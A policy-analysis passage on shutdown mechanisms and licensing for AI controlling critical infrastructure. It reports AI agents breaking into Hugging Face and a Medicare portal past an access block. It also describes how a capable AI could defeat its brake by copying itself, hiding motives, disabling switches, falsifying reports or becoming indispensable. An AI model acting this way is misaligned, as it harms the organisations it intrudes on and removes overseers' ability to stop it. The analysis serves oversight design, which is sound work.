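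The fallback must also take over in time to prevent damage. If a tank will overflow after 20 minutes without control and the nearest engineer is 30 minutes away, disengaging the AI system in 3 seconds only delays the damage.

The operator's 45 seconds don't matter when a fault develops slowly. A system that adds slightly too much chlorine each day might take weeks to make anyone ill, which leaves plenty of time to decide. But the daily change may be too small for anyone to notice, so stopping the system in time depends almost entirely on detecting the fault.

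### How long detection took in 2026

Two incidents in 2026 give some idea of how long an AI company can take to notice that its own systems have gone wrong. In both, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into another organisation's computers. One incident involved Hugging Face, whose website developers use to share AI models and data. The other involved Services Australia, the government agency that runs the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare.

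Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* takes the earliest Hugging Face dates from Hugging Face's own report. The later ones come from Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). The Medicare dates are in Australian time and come from government emails and messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Event | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
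|---|---|---|
| Agents' first known action, or entry to the portal | 9 July | 19 June |
| The other organisation learned of a problem | By 13 July, when it cut off access | 11 September, when staff read OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI contacted the organisation about what its agents had done | 20 July | 10 September |
| Time from first action to OpenAI's knowledge | 11 days | Up to 54 days |

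On 11 July the agents got into the production systems that run Hugging Face's live service. Hugging Face stopped them two days later and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face about the attack without realising that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July OpenAI found that agents had also broken into its own internal systems. While cleaning up, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same attack.

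The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took complete control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets.

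Any human operator would have struggled to keep up with the actions. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 over four or five days, or roughly one every 20 to 25 seconds. Someone who took 45 seconds to decide whether one action was acceptable would have missed the next one.

The Medicare incident did much less damage. An agent researching medical spending got into a health statistics portal after the portal blocked its access to some information. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, only aggregate statistics and internal files, and ministers called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The government set up a taskforce, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report the incident.

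He had good reason to complain. OpenAI found the incident only in a review that it began after the Hugging Face attack in July, so it might otherwise have taken even longer. It then waited 29 days to tell Services Australia, 83 days after the agent entered the portal. Further delays followed in Australia, where OpenAI's email sat unnoticed for a day and a half in an inbox for public security tips, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials heard about it.

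In both cases, OpenAI was running the agents itself and could presumably have stopped them at any time, but it didn't know that it needed to, so a better off switch would have made little difference. In terms of the inequality above, disengagement may have taken seconds while detection took days or weeks.

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack (2026) states that the safeguards on its released products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. If this is right, the technology to detect it existed, and OpenAI had failed to apply it to internal tests. But that is the company's own assessment. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. That scope leaves out the following week, when Hugging Face had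 stopped the attack but OpenAI still hadn't recognised it as its own.

The incidents are weaker evidence about infrastructure. Neither involved an AI system in charge of pumps or power stations, and it is much easier to specify correct behaviour for a valve controller than for a general research agent. A water utility would notice an overflowing tank within minutes, but it might not notice an agent with access to the same network reading files the agent had no reason to open.

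### Legal duties to be able to stop a system

Among major laws, the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a safety brake. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, override the system's output, and halt the system "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or something similar. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

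The words "in a safe state" cover the hospital pump, at least in principle. The Act doesn't mention the 30-second fault, set a time limit or expressly require an automatic brake. A stop button satisfies the wording even if nobody could press it in time. A regulator could reasonably argue that oversight that always comes too late is not effective, and that the Act requires measures to match the system's risks and autonomy, but a provider would have to guess how quickly the system must stop. The Act also lets providers leave some measures to the deployer, so the utility may have to organise part of the brake itself.

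Montana nearly passed requirements closer to Smith's proposal. As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable it and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". Deployers would also have had to consider what a shutdown might disrupt, and to have a plan for running the facility without AI, which they would review and test every year. The bill therefore covered disengagement and fallback, the steps that matter most given the practical problems above.

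None of those duties survived. The version that the Montana Legislature enacted only requires the deployer to write a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system, taking account of a recognised standard. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* confirms that an amendment removed the shutdown requirement. A policy written under federal rules is enough. A good policy might well include a shutdown mechanism, but a water company could obey the law without being able to turn off its AI system.

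The final Act is also narrower, applying only to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a phrase its definitions do not explain. It exempts narrow procedural tasks and preparatory work in much the same terms as Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act. The rest of the law protects people's right to own and use computers against state and local restrictions. Montana's lawmakers mainly kept this right from the original bill, which had combined it with a safety brake.

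The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would impose a shutdown duty on the largest AI companies. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists it as under deliberation. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, contained a similar duty.

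The bill covers companies that offer a system to others, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and used computing power worth more than $100 million to develop it. They would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off particular users or all of them, and shut it down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to take these steps. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime and could face penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying.

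Lawmakers cited the Hugging Face attack in support of the bill, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). But the bill probably would not have covered the attack. Its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test of their hacking ability. The government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents left the test environment, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion still applied. Congress could easily fix this by stating that the exclusion ends when a system affects anyone outside the test.

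The bill's reporting deadline is also weak because the 15 days start only when a company becomes aware of an incident. If the Medicare breach had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it to the US government by 27 August, two weeks before it told Australia. That would have been an improvement, but the deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI knew about the breach. Poor monitoring could even give a company more time to report.

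The bill covers the danger of switching a system off in more detail. The Secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, as well as gradual measures such as slowing the system down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. But the bill does not require a backup. It also sets no notice period, so a hospital that relies on the system might learn of a shutdown order only as the company carried it out.

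The bill's $100 million threshold has the same gap as the European and Californian compute thresholds. It would exclude software that runs one region's power stations, so no company would have to build in a way to stop that software.

### Whether a capable system could defeat its brake

A sufficiently capable AI system might prevent people from stopping it. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* says that a system could copy itself elsewhere, hide its motives or disable the switch, and that models have already tried all three. Smith raised the same objection to his own proposal in 2023. He answered it by citing the Alignment Research Center's tests of GPT-4 and Claude, which found neither model capable enough to worry about.

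That reply was fair in May 2023, but it covered only those two models, and neither is current. Axios notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have since reported that their models broke into real organisations' systems during testing. Smith anticipated that his answer might not last. He wanted research on these abilities to continue, and cited the prospect of more capable models as a reason to regulate frontier developers separately.

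Whether the objection defeats the safety brake depends on what the AI system can access. Under Smith's principle, the system itself should be able to detect and stop its unintended behaviour. If the detector is part of the same program, or runs on the same network with credentials that the program can read, a capable system might be able to switch it off. During the July incident, for example, OpenAI's agents could read 956 secrets stored in the company's own systems, including credentials for one of its cybersecurity monitoring tools.

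A safety mechanism outside the AI system is much harder for the system to defeat than one inside it. For example, a float switch in a storage tank can cut power to the pump when the water gets too high, without software or a network connection, so the program controlling the valve cannot change what the switch does, however intelligent that program is. CISA recommends a similar separation for data. Where possible, data should only flow out of the operational network, so that the AI system does not give attackers a permanent way in.

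The objection is weak for a narrow controller. A program trained only to balance one region's grid has no information about the brake and no way to look for it. According to CISA, AI near physical equipment is typically a predictive model of this kind, while large language models are more common in office networks. The objection becomes serious when a company connects a general-purpose agent to its valves, because the agent may be able to write programs, search the network and predict what the operators will do.

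Even a separate brake has limits. The float switch responds only to the water level, and a capable agent could do harm without raising it, for example by wearing out the pumps with thousands of small changes or by giving operators false reports about water quality. The agent could also avoid being stopped without tampering with the switch, by making itself so useful that nobody wants to turn it off. If turning it off would leave half a city without water for a day, managers will hesitate to do so even when they suspect a fault. A tested fallback reduces this problem too, because it makes stopping the system less disruptive.

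Copying is a harder problem for a kill switch than for an infrastructure brake. If a model copies itself to another company's computers, shutting down the original does not stop the copy. A utility that controls the connection to its valves can still disconnect them from every copy. In case the brake fails, Smith proposes a second point of intervention in the licensed data centre, but this works only while the system is still running there.

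## What a licence for AI infrastructure would require

Under the fourth step of Microsoft's blueprint, a water utility would have to run its AI valve controller in a licensed facility, either its own or a cloud company's. The rule applies only to AI that controls designated critical infrastructure, so the utility could still run its payroll anywhere. To get the licence, the operator would have to design and run the facility so that people can intervene there if the application's safety brake fails. Smith calls this "a second and separate layer of protection".

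In his Senate testimony that September, Smith gave another reason for the rule: the computers themselves can be a weak point. An intruder who controls a machine may be able to disable any safety brake that runs on it. Smith acknowledged that relatively few AI systems had enough control over critical systems to need safety brakes yet, but he wanted the rules ready before that changed.

The blueprint isn't entirely clear about how separate the second layer must be. Its foreword describes data centres that can apply "these safety brakes", which suggests the brakes that developers have already built into the system. A second way to trigger the same brake would help if the utility's operator failed to use it, but not if the brake itself was broken. In his testimony, Smith asked for "another safety brake", which would be more useful.

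A data centre can provide its own brake in two obvious ways. It can cut the network connection between the AI program and the valves, which leaves the program running for engineers to examine, or it can shut down the machine that runs the program. Either way, the utility's fallback has to take over as soon as commands stop arriving. A utility that relies on a distant data centre needs a fallback anyway, because an accidentally severed cable would also stop the commands.

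### How much a second brake adds

Suppose that the utility's brake fails on one in every 100 occasions when the AI system goes wrong, and that the data centre's brake does too. If the failures are independent, so that a fault in one brake makes a fault in the other no more likely, the chance that both fail is:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

This is once in 10,000 occasions, a hundred times better than a single brake. In practice, though, some causes will disable both brakes at once. A power cut could do it, as could a thief with a password that works on both. Suppose that a tenth of each brake's failures have a shared cause of this kind. Shared causes then disable both brakes with a probability of 0.1 × 0.01. The rest of each brake's failures, with a probability of 0.009, are independent and coincide only by chance:

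0.1 × 0.01 + 0.009² = 0.001081

Both brakes now fail together about once in 925 occasions. That is about one-ninth as often as a single brake fails, but more than nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes from shared causes. The table gives the results for other shares, and the number of double failures a country could expect if it had 1,000 such systems and each went wrong four times a year.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both brakes fail | Double failures a year |
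|---|---|---|
| None | Once in 10,000 | 0.4 |
| 1% | Once in 5,050 | 0.8 |
| 10% | Once in 925 | 4.3 |
| 50% | Once in 199 | 20 |
| All (no better than one brake) | Once in 100 | 40 |

A licensing authority would gain more from reducing the causes of failure that the two brakes share than from making one brake more reliable. Suppose a tenth of failures have a common cause. If the data centre makes its own independent failures ten times rarer, both brakes fail about once in 992 occasions, which is hardly an improvement. If the utility and the data centre instead halve the share of failures with a common cause, both brakes fail about once in 1,694 occasions. Licence conditions should therefore require separate passwords, power supplies and network connections, and perhaps software from different suppliers.

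The most important shared cause is probably a fault that nobody notices. If the data centre's staff act only when the utility phones them, neither brake will work when the utility's monitoring misses a fault. If half of all failures were like this, the second brake would only halve the risk. OpenAI's slow detection of its agents' break-ins in 2026 was a failure of this kind.

The data centre's brake therefore needs its own source of information. For example, a separate gauge in the storage tank could send its readings straight to the data centre, which would automatically cut the AI system's connection if the water level left the safe range or the readings stopped. This would also be much faster than a phone call. But each brake adds false alarms. If each wrongly disconnects the system once a month, the utility has to switch to its fallback about twice a month.

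These calculations are also less reliable for a capable agent than for a simple controller, such as a program that only sets valves. Unlike the controller, an agent that has deliberately disabled one safeguard may well try to disable the other. The failures are therefore least likely to be independent in the most dangerous cases.

### What a data-centre operator can see and do

Cloud companies already know a lot about their customers, mostly because they need the information for billing and to keep the machines running. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines which of this information a regulator could use. It focuses mainly on frontier models, but cloud companies would have the same information about a water utility that was a customer.

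| Information | Does the cloud company collect it? | What it would show about the utility's AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, billing address, payment details and internet addresses | Yes | Who is renting the computers |
| Number and type of chips, and hours of use | Yes | The most computation the system could have done |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | Whether the system is active, and any sudden change in its activity |
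| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some companies do | Roughly what kind of work it is doing, such as training or inference |
| Code, data and settings | No | Whether it is sending the right commands to the valves |

The company can often infer the type of work without reading any data. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate for weeks, with distinctive traffic between them and little to the outside world. Heim and colleagues cite a program that classified AI jobs by type of model with 95% accuracy, using technical data from more than 3,000 jobs. But in such studies, researchers had run most of the jobs themselves with fairly standard software, and none was disguised. Even a 5% error rate, or about 50 mistakes in every 1,000 jobs, may be too high if each mistake could lead to a false report to a regulator.

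Even with all of this, the company would not know whether a valve should be open. A command that floods a street looks much like one that fills a tank, since both are short messages to the same address. To tell them apart, the company would have to read the utility's data and understand its water system. Heim and colleagues consider such routine access unacceptable, and cloud contracts generally forbid it unless the customer agrees, the law compels it or the company needs it to keep the machines working.

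Some cloud companies sell "confidential computing", in which the chip protects the customer's code and data even from the company that owns the machine. The same hardware could still allow supervision, by letting a customer prove one fact about a program while keeping the rest secret. For example, a utility might prove that it is running the version of its controller that the regulator tested. Heim and colleagues caution that these techniques were not yet fully proven in everyday use. Even if they work, they would show only that the utility is running the tested version, which could still make mistakes.

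The company has much more power to act than to observe. It controls the building, the machines and the network, so it can lock out intruders, isolate a machine or stop a job. Cloud companies already suspend customers who don't pay or who break the terms of service, and Heim and colleagues rate such enforcement as highly feasible. But they consider it currently impossible to block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data, because the company doesn't know which model is running on which machine.

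If a data centre has to shut down a water utility's valve controller but doesn't know which machines run it, it might have to suspend the utility's whole account, including the software that takes emergency calls from the public. The licence could easily prevent this by requiring the utility to declare those machines.

Shutting down the AI is harder if the utility's software sends its readings to a general-purpose model run by another company. The machines then run under the AI company's account, and stopping them could cut off thousands of other customers. The data centre would need a way to block only the messages between the model and the utility. Smith doesn't discuss this case, though he expects the utility, the data centre and the regulator to stay in regular contact.

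The data centre and its customer also share responsibility for security. The data centre provides guards, firewalls and up-to-date hardware, while the customer secures its own passwords and software. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough against opportunistic attackers if the customer does its part well, but almost certainly not against government-backed hackers. Such hackers might want to steal the weights of a frontier model or black out a city, so ordinary commercial security would be a poor standard for either kind of licence.

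### Knowing the cloud, the customer and the content

Smith borrows much of the rest of his scheme from banking. Banks must verify who their customers are, assess the risk that each one poses and watch for suspicious payments. Regulators call this "know your customer". Smith extends it to three duties, which he calls KY3C:

- Know your cloud: the developer of a powerful model may run it only in a licensed data centre. The aim is to stop attackers from exploiting a badly protected data centre to corrupt the model.
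- Know your customer: in sensitive cases, somebody must check who is using the model. This could be the cloud company, the model's developer or the company that sells the application.
- Know your content: companies that use AI to make or alter images, video or sound must label the results, at least where there is a significant risk of harm.

The labelling duty would not help a water utility. The other two duties would matter mainly for frontier models. Smith wants data-centre operators that run these models to meet standards of cybersecurity, physical security and safety design, and possibly to comply with export controls. Once licensed, an operator would have four continuing duties: to protect the models and exchange information about threats with their developers and the regulator, to check customers in sensitive cases, to help enforce export controls, and to keep a working safety brake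 for AI that controls infrastructure. Smith also suggests that operators could report any use of computing power that looks like a large training run.

Since the safety brake is on the same list as the other duties, Smith appears to have a single licence in mind. That would be awkward for the smaller operators he wants to admit. A water company with one room of servers would need a reliable brake, but it would have no frontier model to protect and no customers to check. A basic licence for running infrastructure controllers, with extra conditions for anyone who hosts frontier models, would make more sense.

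#### How the customer checks would work

Smith leaves the details of customer checks open, including who would collect and keep the data. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, worked out a fuller version for the US government. It would apply only to customers who use about as much computing power as the leading models of 2023 took to train. A cloud company would:

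1. collect proof that the customer is a registered company, with the names of its directors and of anyone who owns at least a quarter of it or otherwise controls it;
2. check these details against government registers and lists of restricted organisations;
3. ask what the computing power is for, and whether the customer will rent it to somebody else;
4. watch for changes, such as a customer who said it would run a model but seems to be training one; and
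5. report high-risk customers to the government and keep records of whom it accepted or refused.

Cloud companies already count the hours that each customer uses a chip, so they can keep a running total of each customer's operations. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. With a threshold of 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly Belfield's estimate for GPT-4, the warnings would come at 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^25. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. The government could also order a cloud company to suspend any customer that broke the rules. A cloud company can suspend a customer at any time, whereas a government can't take back a chip after allowing its export.

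An AI developer could get around the checks by splitting its training among cloud companies. If it did a third with each of three companies, none of them would see enough to issue even the 50% warning. Some bank customers used the same tactic to avoid the rule that US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. They made several smaller deposits instead, which Congress later made a crime.

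Heim and colleagues would have companies that rent out chips monitor the rate of computation as well as the total. They estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations takes around 60,000 of the best chips of the time for 90 days. If a developer used three companies for 30 days each, each company would see only a third of the operations, but it would probably notice a customer renting 60,000 chips at once.

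The cloud companies could also compare their customer lists, though US competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other. Egan and Heim point to a cryptographic method, private set intersection, that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the others.

Experience in banking suggests that such duties need enforcement. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Compliance has since become expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. They expect a scheme for computing power to be much cheaper, because only a handful of customers would reach the threshold. That is plausible as long as the threshold stays high, but Egan and Heim concede that a high threshold misses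 smaller models that could help someone plan a cyberattack or design a dangerous chemical.

A cloud company could find out who a customer is fairly easily, but would have much more trouble learning what the customer intends. It can ask about a project's purpose, but it usually can't verify the answer without looking at the customer's work. A well-funded group could also use a respectable company as a front. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the stricter checks that banks make on risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the owners. These checks are practical for a few dozen customers but not for millions.

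Identity checks might help with an AI system that copies itself to escape a shutdown. Egan and Heim note that a rogue system could try to acquire more computing power, and that an identity check would require it to show that a real company or person was behind the request. But their threshold for checks is based on training, and running a single copy takes far less computation, so the copy could stay well below it.

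Customer checks add almost nothing for infrastructure controllers. A city's water utility has no reason to hide its name, and its software is far too small to trigger a warning. At the rate Heim and colleagues assume for frontier training, one chip could train the regional dispatch controller in about five minutes, which no cloud company would notice among its other work. The infrastructure rule therefore depends on the utility to disclose what its software controls, and on some way to catch a utility that runs that software on unlicensed machines.

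### Comparable rules for data centres

California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, came fairly close to Smith's idea of two brakes. A developer would have had to build in a way to shut down a large model completely before training it, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech. The law firm Pillsbury says the developer's written safety protocol also had to describe the conditions for a full shutdown. The company that ran the computers would have needed its own way to shut down a customer's resources.

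That company would also have had to check its customers. ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, a summary from an association of security professionals, lists identity, business purpose, means of payment and internet addresses among the details to collect, and says the company would have had to keep the records for at least seven years. A California Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier version mentions only a power to shut down resources used to train models, while ASIS International describes a power that also covers resources used to operate them. The difference matters because a model that controls valves has usually finished its training.

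Even so, the bill would have been a poor substitute for Smith's fourth step. Its duties would have applied only when a customer used enough computing power to train a very large model, so most infrastructure operators would have been exempt. It also wouldn't have required a company to get a licence before opening a data centre.

The US Department of Commerce proposed a narrower rule in early 2024. It would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report any who trained very large models. The rule was based partly on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and partly on a 2021 order by President Trump to combat malicious hacking. Critics argued that checking every foreign customer would invade people's privacy and drive business to other countries while doing little to stop hackers.

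The Biden administration left office in January 2025 without making the rule final, and Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back. He did not revoke his own 2021 order, so the government still had some basis for identity checks. Even if it had been made final, the rule would not have protected an American water utility. It would have applied only to foreign customers, and according to Heim and colleagues, it would have let the government restrict their access only if they showed a pattern of using American cloud services for malicious hacking. It would not have let anyone stop an AI system that had simply made a mistake.

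FedRAMP, the programme through which US federal agencies approve cloud services for their own use, is closer to a licence because approval comes before use, although for the market as a whole it works more like a certificate. Heim and colleagues suggest it as a model for security standards because its requirements become stricter as the use becomes more sensitive. An infrastructure licence could do the same, with modest requirements for a village waterworks and much stricter ones for the controller of a national grid. It would also have to require a quick way to disconnect a faulty controller, which a data centre could lack even if all its files were secure, because FedRAMP exists mainly to protect the government's information.

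Other rules make it difficult to put some controllers in a commercial cloud at all. Grid companies in North America must follow the critical infrastructure protection (CIP) cybersecurity standards, which require physical and electronic perimeters around important control computers. These standards developed around equipment on a company's own premises, so a company whose controller shared a public cloud with other customers would have trouble showing an auditor where the perimeter was. CISA's advice on one-way data flow would also be difficult to follow, because a controller in a distant data centre has to send commands into the operational network.

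A grid company would therefore probably apply for a licence for its own control centre, and the same managers would then control both means of stopping the system. Heim and colleagues describe a similar conflict of interest in the AI industry, where one firm may both develop a model and own the data centre, or two firms may have close financial ties, as OpenAI and Microsoft had. Both sides gain from rapid progress, so they have an unusually strong incentive to agree on a false report. Heim and colleagues propose more outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and eventually rules to keep the data centre sufficiently independent of its customers.

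A grid company has less to gain from rapid progress in AI, but its managers may be just as reluctant to cut the power on suspicion alone. The licensing authority could require the engineers who control the second brake to report to someone other than the head of operations, and send its own inspectors to test both brakes.

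## Whether a licensed-infrastructure rule can be enforced

An inspector can test a data centre's shutdown mechanism only if the authority knows where the data centre is. The authority can easily locate one run by a city's water utility, but it would have much more trouble finding a back-room server on which a company runs a powerful model it has downloaded.

People use "licensed infrastructure" for two rules that differ greatly in how easy they are to enforce. An operator rule would require companies that run power, water or transport to keep the AI that controls their equipment in licensed facilities. This is the fourth step of Microsoft's blueprint. A user rule would require everyone who runs a powerful model to do so in a licensed facility, whatever they use it for. Smith's "know your cloud" duty for frontier models goes much of the way towards a user rule.

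### Operators that regulators already inspect

A water utility can't move abroad or hide its reservoirs. US states already inspect the systems that supply people's homes, usually every three years, and the inspection covers pumps and their controls. During these visits, an inspector could ask which program sends commands to the valves, find out which computer runs it, and ask to see that computer's licence.

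The operator rule also works if the computer is abroad. Suppose the utility sends its readings to an unlicensed data centre in another country. The authority has no power over the data centre, but it can fine the utility or order it to go back to its older control software, and either would outweigh the small saving on hosting.

Inspection is probably the only practical way to find these controllers. A regional dispatch controller with 10 million parameters takes up about 20 megabytes at two bytes per parameter. It could run on an ordinary office computer without an AI chip, so regulators could not find it by tracking chip sales or cloud bills.

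Many breaches would be accidental. A supplier might add AI to its control software in an update, and a small utility might not notice. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and most serve fewer than 3,300 people. The authority could prevent many of these breaches by making suppliers declare which of their products contain AI that can move equipment.

Inspectors also need legal authority to check compliance. In March 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity during their inspections of water systems. It withdrew the instruction that October, after several states and water-industry groups challenged it in court. A legislature that wants an operator rule would have to give inspectors this authority explicitly.

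### A trillion-parameter model on one server

The user rule has to cover anyone who can run a powerful model, which takes less equipment than one might expect. On 29 October 2026 the French company Mistral AI released the weights of its largest language model, Mistral Large 4 (news.at, *Mistral Large 4*). This makes it an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run.

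The model has about 1.05 trillion parameters. The memory they take up depends on how precisely the computer stores each one, and engineers often round them to save space, which loses some accuracy. The table shows how many accelerators (specialised AI chips) with 80 gigabytes of memory each would be needed to hold the parameters.

| Bits per parameter | Size of the weights | 80 GB accelerators needed |
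|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,100 GB | 27 |
| 8 | 1,050 GB | 14 |
| 4 | 525 GB | 7 |

A standard AI server has eight accelerators with 640 GB of memory in total. At 4 bits per parameter, the whole model fits and leaves 115 GB for the text it is processing. Mistral's examples all use eight accelerators, and the company offers a compressed version for Nvidia's current Blackwell chips. vLLM's *Mistral Large 3*, a guide to running the previous model, says that model's 4-bit version also runs on Nvidia's older A100 and H100 chips, though no faster and with worse results on very long texts. If the new model behaves the same way, a server bought in 2023 would be enough. Most households could not afford one, but a medium-sized business easily could.

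The model also needs surprisingly little computation because it uses only four of its 128 specialised sub-networks, called experts, at each step, plus one that is always active. About 52 billion parameters are therefore active, which requires roughly 10^11 operations per token. All the experts still have to be in memory because the model may use any of them next.

Mistral's terms let buyers and researchers adapt the model and use it commercially, but anyone who wants to offer it as a service needs a separate commercial licence. That licence is a private contract with Mistral and doesn't give an authority a list of who runs the model. Nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded. Mistral says the model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, but concedes that the model could make real attacks easier.

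Open-weight models are usually less capable than the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights secret. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in October 2025 that open models lagged by about three months on average. That estimate is now more than a year old, and any such figure depends on the tests used. By Mistral's own account, several Chinese open models score higher than Mistral Large 4 on a widely used index.

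How long the user rule would work depends on the size of the gap. If the gap is three months, a rule that keeps a dangerous closed model inside licensed data centres would work for only about three months before people could download a similar model. A one-year gap would give software companies much longer to repair the weaknesses the closed model could find.

### Training is easier to control than use

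Mistral trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia accelerators, according to t3n's *Souveränes ChatGPT?* (2026). That is 475 times as many as it takes to run one copy. Leading developers typically train frontier models on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). A cluster of that size draws over 100 megawatts, and its owner can't easily hide the building or the power lines.

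Few companies make the equipment, either. Nvidia designs most of the chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2023 were high-end AI chips for data centres. A rule about them would hardly affect other uses of computers.

Training also happens once, usually at a site the authority can visit, whereas people can run the finished model in thousands of places at once. Mistral Large 4 needs a server with eight accelerators, so every million accelerators would fill 125,000 such servers.

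Even so, a rule for the largest training runs could miss a model like Mistral's. At the rate Heim and colleagues assume for frontier training, 3,800 chips would need almost four years to reach the Californian threshold. Mistral may well have used faster chips, but probably not fast enough to close that gap. Its published documents don't show whether the model counts as a systemic risk under the EU's lower threshold.

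#### Foreign data centres and private servers

An American authority can't inspect a data centre in Malaysia without that country's agreement, but the United States has some influence through the supply of chips. Since 19 November 2026, its Commerce Department has required a licence to send advanced accelerators to any data centre that serves countries barred from buying them, according to eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations* and TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

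This export rule targets China and has little to do with safety brakes. A foreign data centre with only approved customers could still run any open-weight model without telling anyone. TecnoAndroid points out that an accelerator's location doesn't show who is using it, because a company can rent computing power abroad without importing any parts.

A company that owns its server has no cloud provider, so none of the customer checks in the previous section would apply to it. The authority would need either sales records for every eight-accelerator server or the power to search private premises. Sales records might be practical for new machines. Searching offices to see which model is loaded on a legal server would be far more intrusive than inspecting a pumping station. Few democracies would accept such searches to control a model that anyone can download.

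### Licences built into chips

Some researchers want the chip itself to enforce the rule. O'Gara and colleagues call one version "offline licensing". The licence here is a small computer file, separate from the legal permission, although an authority could choose to issue the files only to companies that hold a legal licence. It would work as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a permanent identity number and stores the licensing body's public key in memory that nobody can alter.
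2. The licensing body issues a file that names the chip and allows it a fixed amount of work. It signs the file with a private key that only it holds.
3. The chip uses the public key to check the signature. It also checks that the file names the right chip and that it has not already accepted a later licence.
4. If everything matches, the chip runs at full power while a meter counts the work. The meter could count arithmetic operations, data moving to and from memory, or clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor.
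5. When the allowance runs out, the licence expires, and the chip shuts down or slows to a reduced speed.
6. The owner applies for a new licence, which the licensing body can refuse.

Suppose a licence covers 30 days of work at full speed, and on day 10 the authority discovers that a company has broken its conditions. The authority refuses to renew the licence, and the chips stop 20 days later. That is much faster than a court case, but too slow to stop a valve fault that bursts a pipe in 30 seconds, so chip licences can't replace a safety brake.

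One-day licences would shorten the wait. But the owner of 100,000 chips would then need 100,000 new licences every day, and a failure at the licensing office would halt the whole data centre by the following day. O'Gara and colleagues list the size of each allowance among the questions researchers still have to settle.

A more basic limitation is that the meter counts work without recording its purpose. Eight chips could use the same allowance to design a vaccine or to look for weaknesses in a power company's network. Such licences could stop a company that the authority has already identified, but they wouldn't help the authority identify it.

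*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more selective design. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that could see all the data and instructions going in and out. This "guarantee processor" could require a licence only for certain kinds of computation, such as work above a compute threshold. It could also let a model run only on approved devices, with its safeguards in place, which is close to what the user rule is meant to achieve for closed models.

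The rules would be in the guarantee processor's software, so whoever writes them could change them as AI develops. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor might have to install an update about every three months, and would block the chip if it didn't. If someone tampered with the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the chip.

#### How mature the designs are

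Parts of the technology needed to license AI chips are already on sale. Many personal computers check a cryptographic signature before they start, and Intel has sold processors with features that customers must buy a licence to unlock. But O'Gara and colleagues describe research on licensing for AI chips as "nascent". Ordinary chip security mostly protects the owner from outsiders, whereas a chip licence has to work even if the attacker is the owner and has physical access to the chip. The attacker might also be a government with a large budget.

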